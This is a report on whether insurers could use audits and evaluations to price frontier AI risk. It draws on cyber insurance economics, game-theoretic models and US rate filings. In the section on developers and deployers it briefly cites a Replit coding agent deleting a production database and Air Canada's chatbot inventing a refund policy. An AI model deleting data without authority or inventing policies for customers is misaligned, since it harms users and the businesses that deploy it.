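# Can insurers use audits to price the risk of frontier AI? Evidence from cyber insurance

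## How insurers set a price and what an audit could add

Cyber insurance covers the losses a firm suffers when its computer systems fail or are attacked, such as stolen data, ransom demands and lost trade. Before selling a policy, an insurer uses information about the applicant's security to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Insurers might do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, those close behind them, and the products that firms build on both. Whether they could depends on what goes into a price and which part of it an outside audit could improve.

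In an audit, an outside party checks evidence rather than relying on the client's word. An evaluation tests what an AI system does, or how often it fails, under set conditions. In red teaming, testers look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail.

### From expected loss to premium

An insurer learns what a policy costs only after selling it, so it has to estimate that cost when setting the price. In *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, Werner and Modlin (2016) build the premium (the price of the policy, usually for one year) from expected losses, the cost of handling claims, the insurer's other expenses, and profit.

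Expected loss is the chance of a claim (frequency) multiplied by its average cost (severity). In one of the textbook's examples, 2 million insured units produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million in all. Frequency is then 5%, severity is $3,000, and the expected loss is $150 per unit. Suppose that handling claims adds $30 and issuing the policy another $20. Commissions and taxes take 15% of whatever the insurer charges, and it wants 5% as profit. The premium P has to satisfy:

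P = 150 + 30 + 20 + 0.15P + 0.05P

which gives P = 200 / 0.80 = $250. The loss ratio, claims and related costs divided by premiums, is 180 / 250, or 72%.

That 5% is partly a return for the owners of the capital the insurer holds in reserve. The insurer needs the reserve because the $150 estimate may be wrong, or it may be right and claims may still be unusually high that year. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, describe the classical premium as expected claims plus a "safety loading". The loading grows with uncertainty. If the insurer wanted 25% instead of 5%, the same client with the same expected loss would pay $333.

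An audit could therefore lower a premium by showing that a particular client is safer than average or by reducing the insurer's doubt about its estimates. Insurers adjust for known differences between clients with relativities, factors that raise or lower a premium, where 1 is the average client. If firms that pass an audit make 80% as many claims as the average firm, their relativity is 0.8. Expected loss falls to $120 and claims handling to $24, the $20 stays the same, and the premium comes to $205.

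If the insurer pays $36 for the audit, the premium returns to $250, and $36 is too little to pay for any audit. If every figure were a thousand times larger, the break-even audit would cost $36,000, which might pay for some real work. For this reason alone, audits make more sense for large policies than for small ones, regardless of how good the audits are.

### Hidden differences and shared causes

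Suppose half of an insurer's applicants have an expected loss of $100 and half $200. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it bases its price on the average, $150. Some of the safe firms realise they are overpaying and leave. This raises the average expected loss among those who stay, so the insurer raises its price and more safe firms leave, a process called adverse selection. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger is high for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, because two products that look alike can have very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models, with dramatically different results even though the models were similarly capable. Their paper is the fullest plan so far for insuring AI, with contributors from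 insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the market the plan describes.

Moral hazard occurs when a client takes less care after buying insurance because the insurer bears the loss. Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays. An audit before the sale cannot detect a client who becomes careless afterward, so audits do little to reduce moral hazard unless the insurer repeats them or the client expects more of them.

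Correlated loss, in which one cause produces claims from many clients at once, is harder still. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 5% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 500, and in about nineteen years out of twenty the count will fall between 455 and 545. If the claims instead all come from a single shared fault that has a 5% chance of occurring and would hit every client, the expected number is still 500, but the insurer sees no claims in nineteen years out of twenty and 10,000 in the other. It needs far more capital to survive that bad year, even though the expected loss is the same.

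Awiszus and colleagues divide cyber risks into three kinds: idiosyncratic risks arise inside one firm, systematic risks come from something firms share, such as common software, and systemic risks spread from firm to firm. An audit of a single client deals mainly with idiosyncratic risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk: losses happen by chance, insurers can assess their probability and size, losses are independent, the largest possible loss is limited, the premium is acceptable to both sides, and there is no moral hazard. A good audit helps directly with assessment and moral hazard but does little to make losses independent.

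Several firms can be involved in insuring one client. A broker finds cover for the client and typically earns a percentage of the premium. A managing general agent chooses clients and sets terms on an insurer's behalf, which is common in new or specialised lines where the insurer lacks expertise. A reinsurer insures the insurer. In one of Werner and Modlin's examples, the reinsurer pays half of the losses between $15 million and $30 million from a catastrophe. The firm best placed to order an audit may not be the one that gains most from it. For example, a managing general agent paid commission on sales has less reason to require a slow audit than the insurer that pays the claims.

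### Developers and deployers

A developer builds a frontier AI model, and a deployer uses it in a product or operation. Trout and colleagues divide deployers into companies that build products on a model, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and companies that use AI agents internally, such as JP Morgan Chase. Both kinds depend on a model they did not build.

Developers and deployers can both lose their own money or owe money to others. Air Canada incurred a liability as a deployer when it had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, it damaged the user's own data. A developer may be sued by people its model harmed, and an agent can also damage the developer's own systems. A deployer also faces the risk that its business will stop if the developer's service goes down.

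These losses can resemble ones that have nothing to do with AI. Leung and colleagues note that an invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, and a tampered document store like a hack. An insurer may therefore cover AI risk under policies written for something else, unless it has excluded AI, as some insurers now do.

Deployers are numerous enough for an insurer to pool their risks, but there are only a handful of developers. If an insurer covered five developers, each with a 5% annual chance of a claim, it would see one claim every four years on average and could wait decades to learn whether a discount for a good audit was justified. Trout and colleagues confine most of their plan to firms downstream of the developers. For the developers' own catastrophic risks, they suggest other arrangements, including government support and a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies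 it covers).

The developers of frontier models matter to every deployer's insurer, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the enterprise market for access to these models. An evaluation of one of their models applies to thousands of deployers at once. It could change the insurer's estimate of the risk for all of them, and of how bad a shared failure might be. It cannot distinguish between two deployers that use the same model, though their risks may differ widely depending on the safeguards each has added.

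### Four sources of information

The cheapest source of information is self-assessment, a questionnaire in which the client describes its own controls. Trout and colleagues write that clients often answer wrongly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation, and the answers describe only one moment in the year. An external scan, an automated check of a firm's internet-facing systems, takes minutes and needs no cooperation from the firm, but it can't examine internal systems. It might find an unpatched server, but it wouldn't show whether anyone reviews the payments that an internal AI agent approves.

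When a client orders an audit, the auditor examines the firm from the inside, but the client picks the auditor, agrees the scope and decides whether to show anyone the result. The trade is also young, and the quality of its audits is uncertain. By some estimates, the UK alone has more than 500 firms offering AI assurance, and Trout and colleagues report that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. An insurer can instead commission the audit itself, so that it sets the questions and the auditor answers to it, but cyber insurers seldom do this.

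Trout and colleagues argue that insurers would discipline auditors, since an insurer pays when an auditor misses something. That incentive is real, but insurers also want to win clients. When cover is plentiful and insurers are competing for business, one that demands an intrusive audit can lose the sale to one that sends a short form, a race to the bottom that Trout and colleagues also warn about. Even when an insurer commissions the audit, the client still controls access to its systems and can limit what the auditor sees.

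### Ranking, level and durability

An audit finding can be true and still be of little use in setting a premium. Its usefulness depends on whether it lets the insurer rank clients by risk (ranking), whether it gives the size of the risk in claims or money (level), and whether it stays true through the policy year (durability).

Actuaries formally distinguish between whether prices rank policies correctly by risk and whether they are set at the right level. A common measure of ranking is the Gini score, which *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) calls "purely rank based" because changing the prices without changing their order leaves the score the same. The property that concerns level is called auto-calibration. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) describes it as meaning that each group of policies charged the same price pays for its own claims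 on average.

Suppose three clients have expected losses of $100, $150 and $200, and the insurer has no expenses. If it charges them $140, $150 and $160, it ranks them correctly and collects the right total, $450. But it overcharges the safest client by $40 and undercharges the riskiest by $40, which is how adverse selection starts. If it charges everyone $150, the price matches the group's average loss but doesn't separate safer clients from riskier ones. An insurer needs prices that both rank clients by risk and match their expected losses. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) therefore treats the Gini index as a sensible measure of how well prices separate risks only when the average loss among clients charged each price equals that price.

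For AI, level is where most of the difficulty lies. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × shared-cause loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Evaluations would supply the probability, red teaming would supply the upper range of severity, and records of AI use would supply the exposure. The formula is simplified and has no separate term for expenses. A larger problem is that an evaluation measures how often a system fails, while an insurer needs to know how often it will receive a claim. Suppose a deployer's agent handles 100,000 customer requests a year and makes errors on 1% of them, or 1,000 requests. If one error in 10,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect a claim every ten years, and if one in 1,000 does, it should expect one every year. The right premium would be ten times higher in the second case, but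 the evaluation cannot show which case applies. A rival agent with half the error rate would still rank as safer, provided its errors were no more harmful.

Insurers can use claims records to estimate how audit results relate to losses, but a simple comparison is not enough. Werner and Modlin construct an example in which a territory's true relativity is 0.63, but a raw count of losses gives 0.75 because expensive homes cluster there. Firms that buy audits may likewise be larger than others or run riskier systems. A raw comparison of their claims would then misstate how much a good audit result should change the price.

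Durability matters because a premium pays for the coming year. Awiszus and colleagues describe models in which the claim rate changes over time, so that expected claims are the rate added up over the whole policy period:

expected claims = ∫ λ(t) dt, from the start of the policy to its end

An audit at the start of a policy gives information about λ(0), the rate on the first day. If that rate is 5% a year and climbs steadily to 10% by the last day, the expected loss in the earlier example is $225, not $150. If every client's rate climbs in the same proportion, an insurer relying on the audit will still rank clients correctly but underestimate their expected losses. The ranking may also be wrong if clients' rates change by different proportions, for example because one client gives its agent permission to move money.

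Such changes are likely within a year. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean three doublings during a one-year policy. They recommend repeating technical tests, for example every quarter, and collecting data on clients' AI use from the model providers. By the tenth month, a shallow check repeated every week may be more useful to an insurer than a deep audit done before the policy was sold.

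### Pricing, refusing and repairing

Pricing is the most demanding use of an audit finding because the insurer has to turn the finding into a number and keep that number for a year. The number is also only part of the price. According to IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing*, a commentary on how insurers price individual business risks, the underwriter's central question is whether to accept the risk and, if so, at what limits and price, and market conditions also affect the final premium.

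An insurer needs less information to refuse cover than to set a price. It only has to know that an applicant's risk is above a threshold, not how far above. Werner and Modlin describe underwriting guidelines that work this way, with the insurer declining applicants who have certain characteristics or referring them to a senior underwriter. An insurer that can't price a risk precisely but doesn't want to refuse it can also lower the policy limit, the most it will pay, which caps its loss if it has misjudged the risk.

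An insurer can also use a finding to tell the client what to fix. It does not need a relativity for that, but it does need to know that the repair will reduce losses, and a ranking alone cannot establish this. Firms that keep good records of their AI agents' actions may have fewer claims because their managers are careful. If so, requiring a careless firm to keep such records will achieve less than the comparison suggests. The case for repair is simple when the fault plainly causes the loss, as when an agent has permission to delete a database but does not need it. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time for repairs in between. Clients who fix the faults would keep their terms, and those who do not would face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

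## What economic models say about audits and premiums

An insurer should change a client's premium after an audit if the result changes how much the insurer expects to pay in claims. The size of the change should depend on how much risk varies between clients and how often audit results are wrong.

### What a pass is worth

If half of a group of clients each have a 2% chance per year of a single $10 million loss and the other half have a 6% chance, their expected annual losses are $200,000 and $600,000 per client. An insurer that can't tell the two halves apart has to base its premiums on the average, $400,000, plus expenses and profit, which these figures leave out.

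Suppose an audit classifies 80% of each group correctly. Out of 100 clients, 50 pass, of whom 40 are safe and 10 are risky. The expected loss of a client that passes is therefore

0.8 × $200,000 + 0.2 × $600,000 = $280,000

Among the 50 that fail, 10 are safe and 40 are risky, and the expected loss is $520,000. A client that passes saves $120,000, which more than covers a $100,000 audit. If the audit is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss is $360,000 for clients that pass and $440,000 for those that fail. Passing then saves $40,000, which is less than the audit costs, so the client would have done better not to buy it.

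Even the 80% audit isn't worth buying for a client that has to pay before it knows the result. A safe client has a one in five chance of failing, so its average premium is 0.8 × $280,000 + 0.2 × $520,000 = $328,000. This saves it $72,000, which is less than the audit costs. The audit would have to be right about 85% of the time for a safe client to expect to gain from it.

| Clients classified correctly | Expected loss after a pass | Expected loss after a fail | Saving for a client that passes | Average saving for a safe client |
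|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $360,000 | $440,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 80% | $280,000 | $520,000 | $120,000 | $72,000 |
| 90% | $240,000 | $560,000 | $160,000 | $128,000 |

Other clients pay for these savings. The average premium is still $400,000, and the audits add to the total cost. Clients as a whole gain only if the audit changes what somebody does. For example, safe firms might refuse to pay more than $350,000 for cover. At the pooled price they would go uninsured, leaving only risky firms in the market at $600,000 each. With the 80% audit, a safe firm has an 80% chance of an offer at $280,000, which is $70,000 below its limit. It would pay up to $56,000 for that chance.

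An audit may also identify one group more accurately than the other. If a lenient auditor passes 95% of safe clients and 70% of risky ones, the expected loss is about $370,000 after a pass, barely below the pooled figure, and about $543,000 after a fail. An insurer could reasonably refuse or surcharge clients that fail while giving almost no discount to those that pass.

### Checking clients who say they are safe

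An insurer can ask clients about their security and audit only some of the answers. *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game* (Laszka, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) works out which answers the insurer should audit. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other doesn't and may reveal it through its actions. Here the client knows its security level t, the chance that it gets through the year without an incident, but the insurer knows only how common each level is.

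The client reports a level, truthfully or not. The insurer then decides whether to pay for an audit, which always reveals the true level, and names a premium. The client accepts if it prefers being insured at that price to bearing the risk itself. Because it dislikes risk, it will pay somewhat more than its expected loss. With wealth W, possible loss L and a function U that gives the value it places on each amount of money, the highest premium p it will accept satisfies

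U(W − p) = (1 − t) × U(W − L) + t × U(W)

Laszka and colleagues solve an example numerically, with wealth of 10, a loss of 5 and security levels of 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%. Half of the clients are at one of the two lowest levels, but none reports either level. The insurer never audits clients that report 80% or less. It audits all clients that report 95% if an audit costs less than 0.22, and none of them if it costs more. The 0.22 threshold means little outside this example, in which the average client has a 27.5% chance of an incident each year.

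The insurer recovers the cost of audits from clients that overstate their security, because it can charge them more after an audit. It loses money on the honest clients it audits. By the formula above, a client at the 95% level would pay at most 0.34 for cover that costs the insurer 0.25 on average, and that margin of 0.09 is smaller than the lowest audit cost in the example, 0.16.

Honest clients don't gain either. After an audit, the insurer charges the most that the client will accept. The model has no rival insurer to offer less, which limits what it can show about discounts. The only penalty for lying in the model is a corrected premium, and Laszka and colleagues suggest adding penalties and checks made after a claim.

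### Auditing only after a claim

Laszka and Panaousis later helped to build a model of audits after a claim, presented in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from the fact that insurers give discounts based on what clients report about themselves. Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine UK underwriters, of whom eight used self-reported forms and one used on-site audits.

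In one game-theoretic model, some clients have invested in an extra security measure and some have not. Any client can claim a premium discount for the measure, and the insurer grants it without checking. If a breach follows, the insurer either pays the claim immediately or orders an audit first. If the audit shows that the client never made the investment, the insurer refuses to pay and the client bears the whole loss.

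For their simulations, Panda and colleagues took prices from insurers' filings in California and losses from 12,000 cyber incidents. An information firm with $40 million in revenue has a 1.5% yearly chance of a breach, with a median loss of $170,000. It would pay a premium of $3,630, with a discount of up to 25%. Quotes for a security audit ran from $5,000 to $100,000, so even the cheapest audit would cost the insurer more than the premium if it ordered one before the sale.

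After a claim the sums look different. Auditing saves the insurer the loss l whenever the client lied, and costs a every time. If φ is the share of clients that really made the investment, auditing pays when

(1 − φ) × l > a, which is the same as φ < (l − a) / l

If an audit costs $5,000, the insurer can safely stop auditing only if more than 97% of clients have invested in the security measure. If an audit costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 41%. Above the threshold, the insurer never audits and every client claims the discount. Below it, the insurer audits some claims, and some clients without the measure still claim the discount.

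The insurer needs to audit only a minority of claims to deter lying. A client that lies to get the 25% discount gains $908, but loses $170,000 if it has a breach, which has a 1.5% chance of happening, and the insurer audits the claim. The expected loss equals the gain when the insurer audits 36% of claims from clients with the discount, or 7% if the discount is only 5%. Fewer audits would deter a client that dislikes risk. At $5,000 an audit, checking 36% of claims costs at most $27 per client per year.

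The model probably understates the case for auditing claims, because it leaves the insurer's estimate of φ unchanged after a breach. Panda and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a firewall cuts losses by 80%, and they apply it to the chance of a breach. Clients without a firewall would then be five times as likely to make a claim. If they were 10% of clients, they would make 36% of claims, and an audit would be worth up to about $61,000 rather than $17,000.

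Yet cyber insurers rarely do this. Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer that had refused a cyber claim because the client had not kept to the security practices in its contract. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, suggest that an insurer known for looking for reasons not to pay will lose customers, because an insurance policy is a promise to pay. The model omits this effect. The threat of refusing a claim is also weaker against a client with few assets. A start-up that would go bankrupt after a $10 million loss risks only its own assets by lying to its insurer.

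### Discounts for measured effort

Both games treat the client's security as fixed before it applies. Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), let the client choose how much effort to make after seeing the contract. A single insurer, out to maximise its profit, screens the client and gets a noisy measurement of that effort. It then offers

premium = base price − α × measured effort

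and covers a share β of any loss. The client can refuse.

The discount is meant to counter moral hazard. If the policy covers 80% of losses, a client that spends $1,000 to prevent $2,000 of expected losses keeps only $400 of the benefit. It won't spend the money unless the discount is worth at least $600. The insurer saves $1,600 in expected claims, so any discount between $600 and $1,600 leaves both better off.

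Measurement errors reduce that room. They make the discount uncertain, so the insurer has to lower the base price to compensate a client that dislikes risk. In the model, this costs the insurer ½ × γ × α² × σ², where γ is the client's dislike of risk, α is the discount rate and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the discount rate quadruples the cost. An insurer with an imprecise audit should therefore offer small discounts, even if the audit is right on average.

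Khalili and colleagues prove that a lone client never puts more effort into security with insurance than without it, however accurate the screening. More accurate screening raises the insurer's profit and, under some conditions, restores part of the lost effort. The result can change when two clients' security affects each other, as when malware spreads between them. Without insurance, each ignores the protection that its security gives the other. An insurer that covers both pays for both sets of losses, so it has a reason to reward that protection. With accurate enough screening, total effort can be higher than it was without insurance.

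The effect of insurance on security depends heavily on how strongly clients affect each other. In a longer paper with the same main title, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018) give one example in which a unit of one client's effort protects the other client 50% as much as it protects the client itself. Insurance with accurate screening then improves security. When they lower the figure to 15%, insurance makes security worse.

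The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, describes a study that provides some evidence against the more pessimistic result. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen used data from a large US broker and found no sign that firms' cyber risk rose after they bought insurance. But Ning also found that security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums, and that insurers managed their exposure mainly by capping cover. The Geneva Association says that contracts that reward clients for protecting one another "remain theoretical".

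The Geneva Association mentions a model in which an insurer covers a service provider together with its customers, as long as the insurer can get the provider to improve its security. Such a contract would suit AI better than it suits most cyber risks, because an AI developer and its deployers have much the same relationship. But a discount large enough to influence a deployer may be trivial to a company the size of OpenAI or Google.

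### Why competing insurers may audit too little

The signalling and screening models each assume a single insurer, which keeps whatever it learns. An insurer with competitors may be unable to recover the cost of an audit.

In the 80% audit example, the insurer could pay the $100,000 itself. Half of its applicants would fail, and they could go to a rival that still charges everyone $400,000. The insurer would then have to recover the cost of two audits from each client it keeps, so it would need to charge $280,000 + $200,000 = $480,000. Nobody would pay that when the rival charges less. The audit would be worth ordering only if it cost less than $60,000.

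Even a cheaper audit may not be worth paying for if the client can take the result to another insurer. A rival that sees the report can offer $280,000 without paying for an audit. Keeping the report secret helps only a little, since a client with an unusually low quote can show rivals that instead. Each insurer would rather another one paid for the audit, and possibly none does. If the result did stay private, an insurer would be willing to pay for the audit, because it could charge a safe client just under $400,000 and keep most of the benefit, leaving little for the client.

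If the client pays for the audit, it can show the result to every insurer. This solves the free-rider problem, but the auditor may be more lenient because the client is paying.

Rival insurers can also win clients by not requiring an audit. Risky clients have the most to gain from this, since they would pay $472,000 on average after an audit and $400,000 without one. The rival should eventually lose money on them, but it may take a long time to notice. If it insured 50 clients that had failed an audit elsewhere, it should expect 2.6 claims a year, while its prices allow for two. In about half of all years, it would see two or fewer.

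Cyber insurance offers better evidence that clients are drawn to a lighter process than that rivals reuse results. Woods and Moore describe a "race to the bottom" in risk assessment, with brokers steering applicants to the insurers with the least stringent application procedures. Many of the underwriters they interviewed hoped that cover would become scarcer so that they could ask tougher questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) also links light-touch questionnaires to soft markets, in which cover is plentiful. Payment card companies avoided this problem by writing one security standard and enforcing it together, but Woods and Moore think that insurers who did the same would probably break competition law.

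Discounts can be useful even when insurers compete. Khalili and colleagues cite a model by Yang and Lui of a competitive market in which insurance encourages clients to invest in security, but only if insurers can observe the investment. In practice, someone has to pay for that observation.

### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations need loss probabilities, which the models assume. *SoK*, a review of cyber insurance research by Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti, explains why insurers have trouble finding them. Firms hide incidents to protect their reputations, so public databases over-represent large cases and those that firms must report by law. Attack methods also change quickly, which makes old records less useful. If the true probabilities in the opening example were 4% and 12%, the audit would rank clients as well as before, but the insurer would charge $280,000 to clients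 with an expected loss of $560,000.

The example also assumes that every client would lose the same amount. Awiszus and colleagues cite research on hacking breaches in which frequency and severity rise together. That pattern would make a good audit more valuable. If safe clients stood to lose $5 million instead of $10 million, passing the 80% audit would save $150,000, up from $120,000.

The audit's error rate is even harder to estimate. Laszka and colleagues assume there are no errors. Khalili and colleagues allow errors but assume that they average zero and that the insurer knows their typical size. An insurer that believes its audit is 80% accurate when the true figure is 60% will charge each client that passes $80,000 too little and each client that fails $80,000 too much. The overcharges make up for the undercharges only if the clients that fail stay, and the higher premium gives them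 a strong reason to leave.

An insurer would be slow to discover the mistake from its claims. Even if the audit is 80% accurate, an insurer with 100 clients that passed and 100 that failed should expect 2.8 claims a year from the first group and 5.2 from the second. In about one year in four, the clients that passed would make at least as many claims as those that failed. Pooling data across insurers would help, but Woods and Moore report that a few insurers tend to hold most of the claims data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

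Errors also won't average out to zero if clients learn what the audit measures. Woods and Moore warn that firms may try to improve a security score rather than reduce the risk behind it. In the screening model, a client can raise its expected score only by making a real effort. Actual clients have easier ways to raise their scores, and if they used them, scores would drift upwards while losses stayed the same.

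Whether clients' losses are independent matters most for what it costs an insurer to cover its worst year. An insurer might have 100 clients, each with a 2% chance of a $10 million loss, all from one fault they share. Premiums equal to the expected loss, $200,000 each, would bring in $20 million, but the fault would cost $1 billion. If the insurer must hold the other $980 million as capital, and investors want 5% a year on it, each client's premium rises by $490,000. An audit programme that halved the chance of the fault would cut each client's expected loss by $100,000 but leave this capital charge almost unchanged.

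The 2018 paper by Khalili and colleagues includes correlated losses. The correlation has no effect on the contract if the insurer cares only about average profit. A risk-averse insurer gets clients to make more effort as their losses become more correlated. But that result assumes perfect screening, and the clients' extra effort does not make their losses less correlated.

Audit errors can be correlated too, although the two-client model assumes they are independent. An auditor that runs the same test on every client will miss the same fault in all of them, and an insurer that gives discounts for passing may end up insuring many clients that share that fault. This is especially dangerous when many deployers build on one AI model.

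## What cyber insurers examine before they quote

The economic models assume that someone measures the client's security, before the sale or after a claim, but cyber insurers mostly ask clients about their own security. Evidence of how insurers use the answers to set a price comes from US insurers' filings with state regulators and from interviews with underwriters.

### Inside a rate schedule

US insurers that sell in the "admitted" market must file their policies, application forms and pricing rules with each state. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, covering 2007 to 2017, for *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019). Sixty-nine contained a distinct rate schedule, the tables and formulas an insurer uses to calculate a premium. Insurers can avoid some of these filing requirements by selling in the non-admitted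 market, which by some accounts has a sizeable share of US cyber insurance. The filings may therefore be a poor guide to how insurers price coverage for large or unusual clients.

The simplest schedules have one price for everyone. In an example from a presentation of Romanosky and colleagues' research, the insurer puts the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It wants 35% of the premium as profit, so it charges $99.60 / 0.65 = $153. Nineteen of the 69 schedules had flat rates like this, four of them with a basic adjustment for hazard. Another 11 started from a base rate and adjusted it for things like industry and claims history. In the remaining 39, the client's answers about security also affected the price.

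Hartford Steam Boiler's *HSB Total Cyber Rate and Rule Manual* (2015) is a schedule of this last kind. Suppose a retailer with $60 million in revenue wants cover for the cost of responding to a data breach, with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible. The retailer stores customers' account numbers but not their Social Security numbers.

| Step | The retailer | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
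| Base rate | Revenue between $50 million and $100 million | n/a | $5,225 |
| Industry | Holds account numbers only | 1.000 | $5,225 |
| Limit | $1 million | 1.000 | $5,225 |
| Deductible | $25,000 | 0.95 | $4,964 |
| Individual risk | 15 criteria, each from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.35 to 3.5 | $1,737 to $17,373 |

*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2019) uses the same factors to reach $4,964 but leaves out the last step, which accounts for security. Eleven of the 15 criteria in that step concern how the client manages its risks, including its encryption, backups and staff. The other four are the complexity of its operations, the data it holds, its past incidents and its previous insurance. The insurer multiplies the 15 marks together and keeps the result between 0.35 and 3.5. Ten top marks are enough to reach the lower limit, so the other five can't lower the result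 any further.

On paper, security has a large effect on the premium. The eleven management criteria alone can change it about eightfold, while revenue can change it about fivefold within the range the manual covers. Industry has an even larger effect, with factors from 0.804 to 10.74. A hospital with the same revenue as the retailer would pay $18,659 with perfect marks, more than the retailer would pay with the worst possible marks.

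Audits have only a small effect on the premium. "Security Testing and Auditing" is one of the 15 criteria, and a top mark takes 10% off the premium, or $496 for the retailer. If the retailer added cover for computer attacks, extortion and lawsuits over lost data, with the lowest sublimits, the premium before any marks would be about $22,447 and the discount would be $2,245. The cheapest security audit that Panda and colleagues found cost $5,000, more than either discount. An audit might also help the client earn better marks for encryption or backups, but the insurer bases all the marks on answers to application questions, so the client can earn them without an audit.

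### Where the factors come from

Romanosky and colleagues found that 56 of the filings explained how insurers had set their prices. Some insurers used published surveys, some relied on their underwriters' judgement, and several started from competitors' prices. Romanosky (2022), in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, a presentation to a US government advisory council, translates this last practice as "We're using someone else's guess." One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another took its loss trend from fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, because the limits were similar.

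A competitor's price may be about right, and regulators expect insurers to revise their rates as claims come in. But a discount for encryption shows only that an insurer believes firms that use encryption are safer. With so few claims, these insurers could hardly have known whether such firms lose 10% less or 40% less, or whether encryption was the reason. According to Romanosky's presentation, insurers don't know which controls reduce risk the most.

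The discounts insurers report are also smaller than Hartford Steam Boiler's manual would allow. In a doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, Woods (2019) examined 26 pricing schemes filed in California. Adjustments for security raised or lowered premiums by up to about 25%, and underwriters had a lot of discretion. One insurer gave a 25% discount only if the client answered all ten of its security questions satisfactorily. On a premium the size of the retailer's, that averages $124 per answer, which won't pay for much security. In Hartford Steam Boiler's schedule, three top marks out of 15 would earn a discount of slightly more than 25%, but the filings don't show how often its underwriters gave top marks.

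### What the application forms cover

The application form is a self-assessment, and insurers differ widely in how much they ask. Romanosky and colleagues compared 34 questionnaires. The median had 26 questions and the longest had almost 70. Insurers asked in detail about the sensitive data a client held and whether it followed the payment card industry's security rules. They asked much less about its computer systems, and only one insurer asked how much the client spent on security. They often asked whether a client had a security policy, but seldom what was in it.

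The forms also only partly matched recognised security standards. Of 24 UK and US forms written between 2008 and 2016, 23 covered protection from malware and 19 covered backups. None covered inventories of the client's devices or software, although these are the first two items on the Center for Internet Security's list of critical controls. Only one mentioned administrator privileges, which let a user change or disable a whole system, and only in a question about social media accounts.

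Some of the gaps make sense for an insurer. A policy usually lasts a year, so an insurer has more reason to ask about backups, which can reduce this year's claims, than about better software development, which may take years to have an effect. Policies also cover only certain losses, and an insurer has little reason to ask how a company protects trade secrets if it doesn't cover their theft. Other gaps Woods found are harder to explain this way. Underwriters rated access control and asset management as important, yet their forms contained few questions about either. Woods suggests that underwriters may get this information in other ways, or that a few questions may be enough.

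Even a truthful answer can mislead an insurer. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, a 2020 study by Nurse, Axon and colleagues, describes a form with a yes-or-no question about whether a firm runs quarterly penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into its systems. A firm that tests every month may feel it has to answer no. Another firm can truthfully report that it trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails even if more employees fall for test emails each time.

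The answers often matter more for whether the insurer offers cover than for what it charges. One underwriter told Woods that many technical controls "wouldn't necessarily affect price", and another said that such controls might make an offer of cover more likely.

### Phone calls and site visits

Of the nine UK underwriters whose interviews Panda and colleagues reported, eight used application forms and one used on-site audits. Woods apparently describes the same interviews more fully in his thesis. By his count, seven of the nine telephoned the applicant's IT team, four used external intelligence, three used automated risk assessment tools and two spoke to the board. Panda and colleagues also list three underwriters who used external audits. The thesis has no such category, so these may be the three who used automated tools. If so, only one of the nine regularly used anything that would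 normally count as an audit.

Woods's interviews are most useful for showing that underwriters avoided site visits because they saw them as expensive and intrusive. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common a practice is across the market, and Woods conducted them before insurers tightened their requirements.

Many underwriters preferred to talk to the client, and five of the nine used calls to judge its "security culture". One asked for the CV of the client's chief information security officer (CISO) and compared this to checking a pilot's CV before insuring a plane. Another looked up whether the CISO spoke at industry events. But one underwriter found calls "often [a] waste of time" because the people on the line didn't know the answers.

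An experienced underwriter may learn a lot from such a call. But two underwriters can form different impressions from the same call, and an insurer will struggle to compare those impressions with claims years later. A form provides less depth, but every client answers the same questions.

Nurse and colleagues held a focus group with 12 UK-based insurance professionals, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. The insurer AXIS sponsored the research. Participants said that insurers assess small and large firms quite differently. Small firms are too numerous to examine individually and tend to see detailed questions as an obstacle, so the insurer may have little more than their forms. For large firms, the insurer might meet the chief information security officer, read reports and attend detailed security presentations.

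Large clients often need more cover than one insurer will sell, so several insurers share the risk. Woods reports that they may all question the client on a single call and see only the lead insurer's form, or no form at all. Each insurer then learns more from this deeper review than it would about a small firm, but gets less information that it can compare with its other clients.

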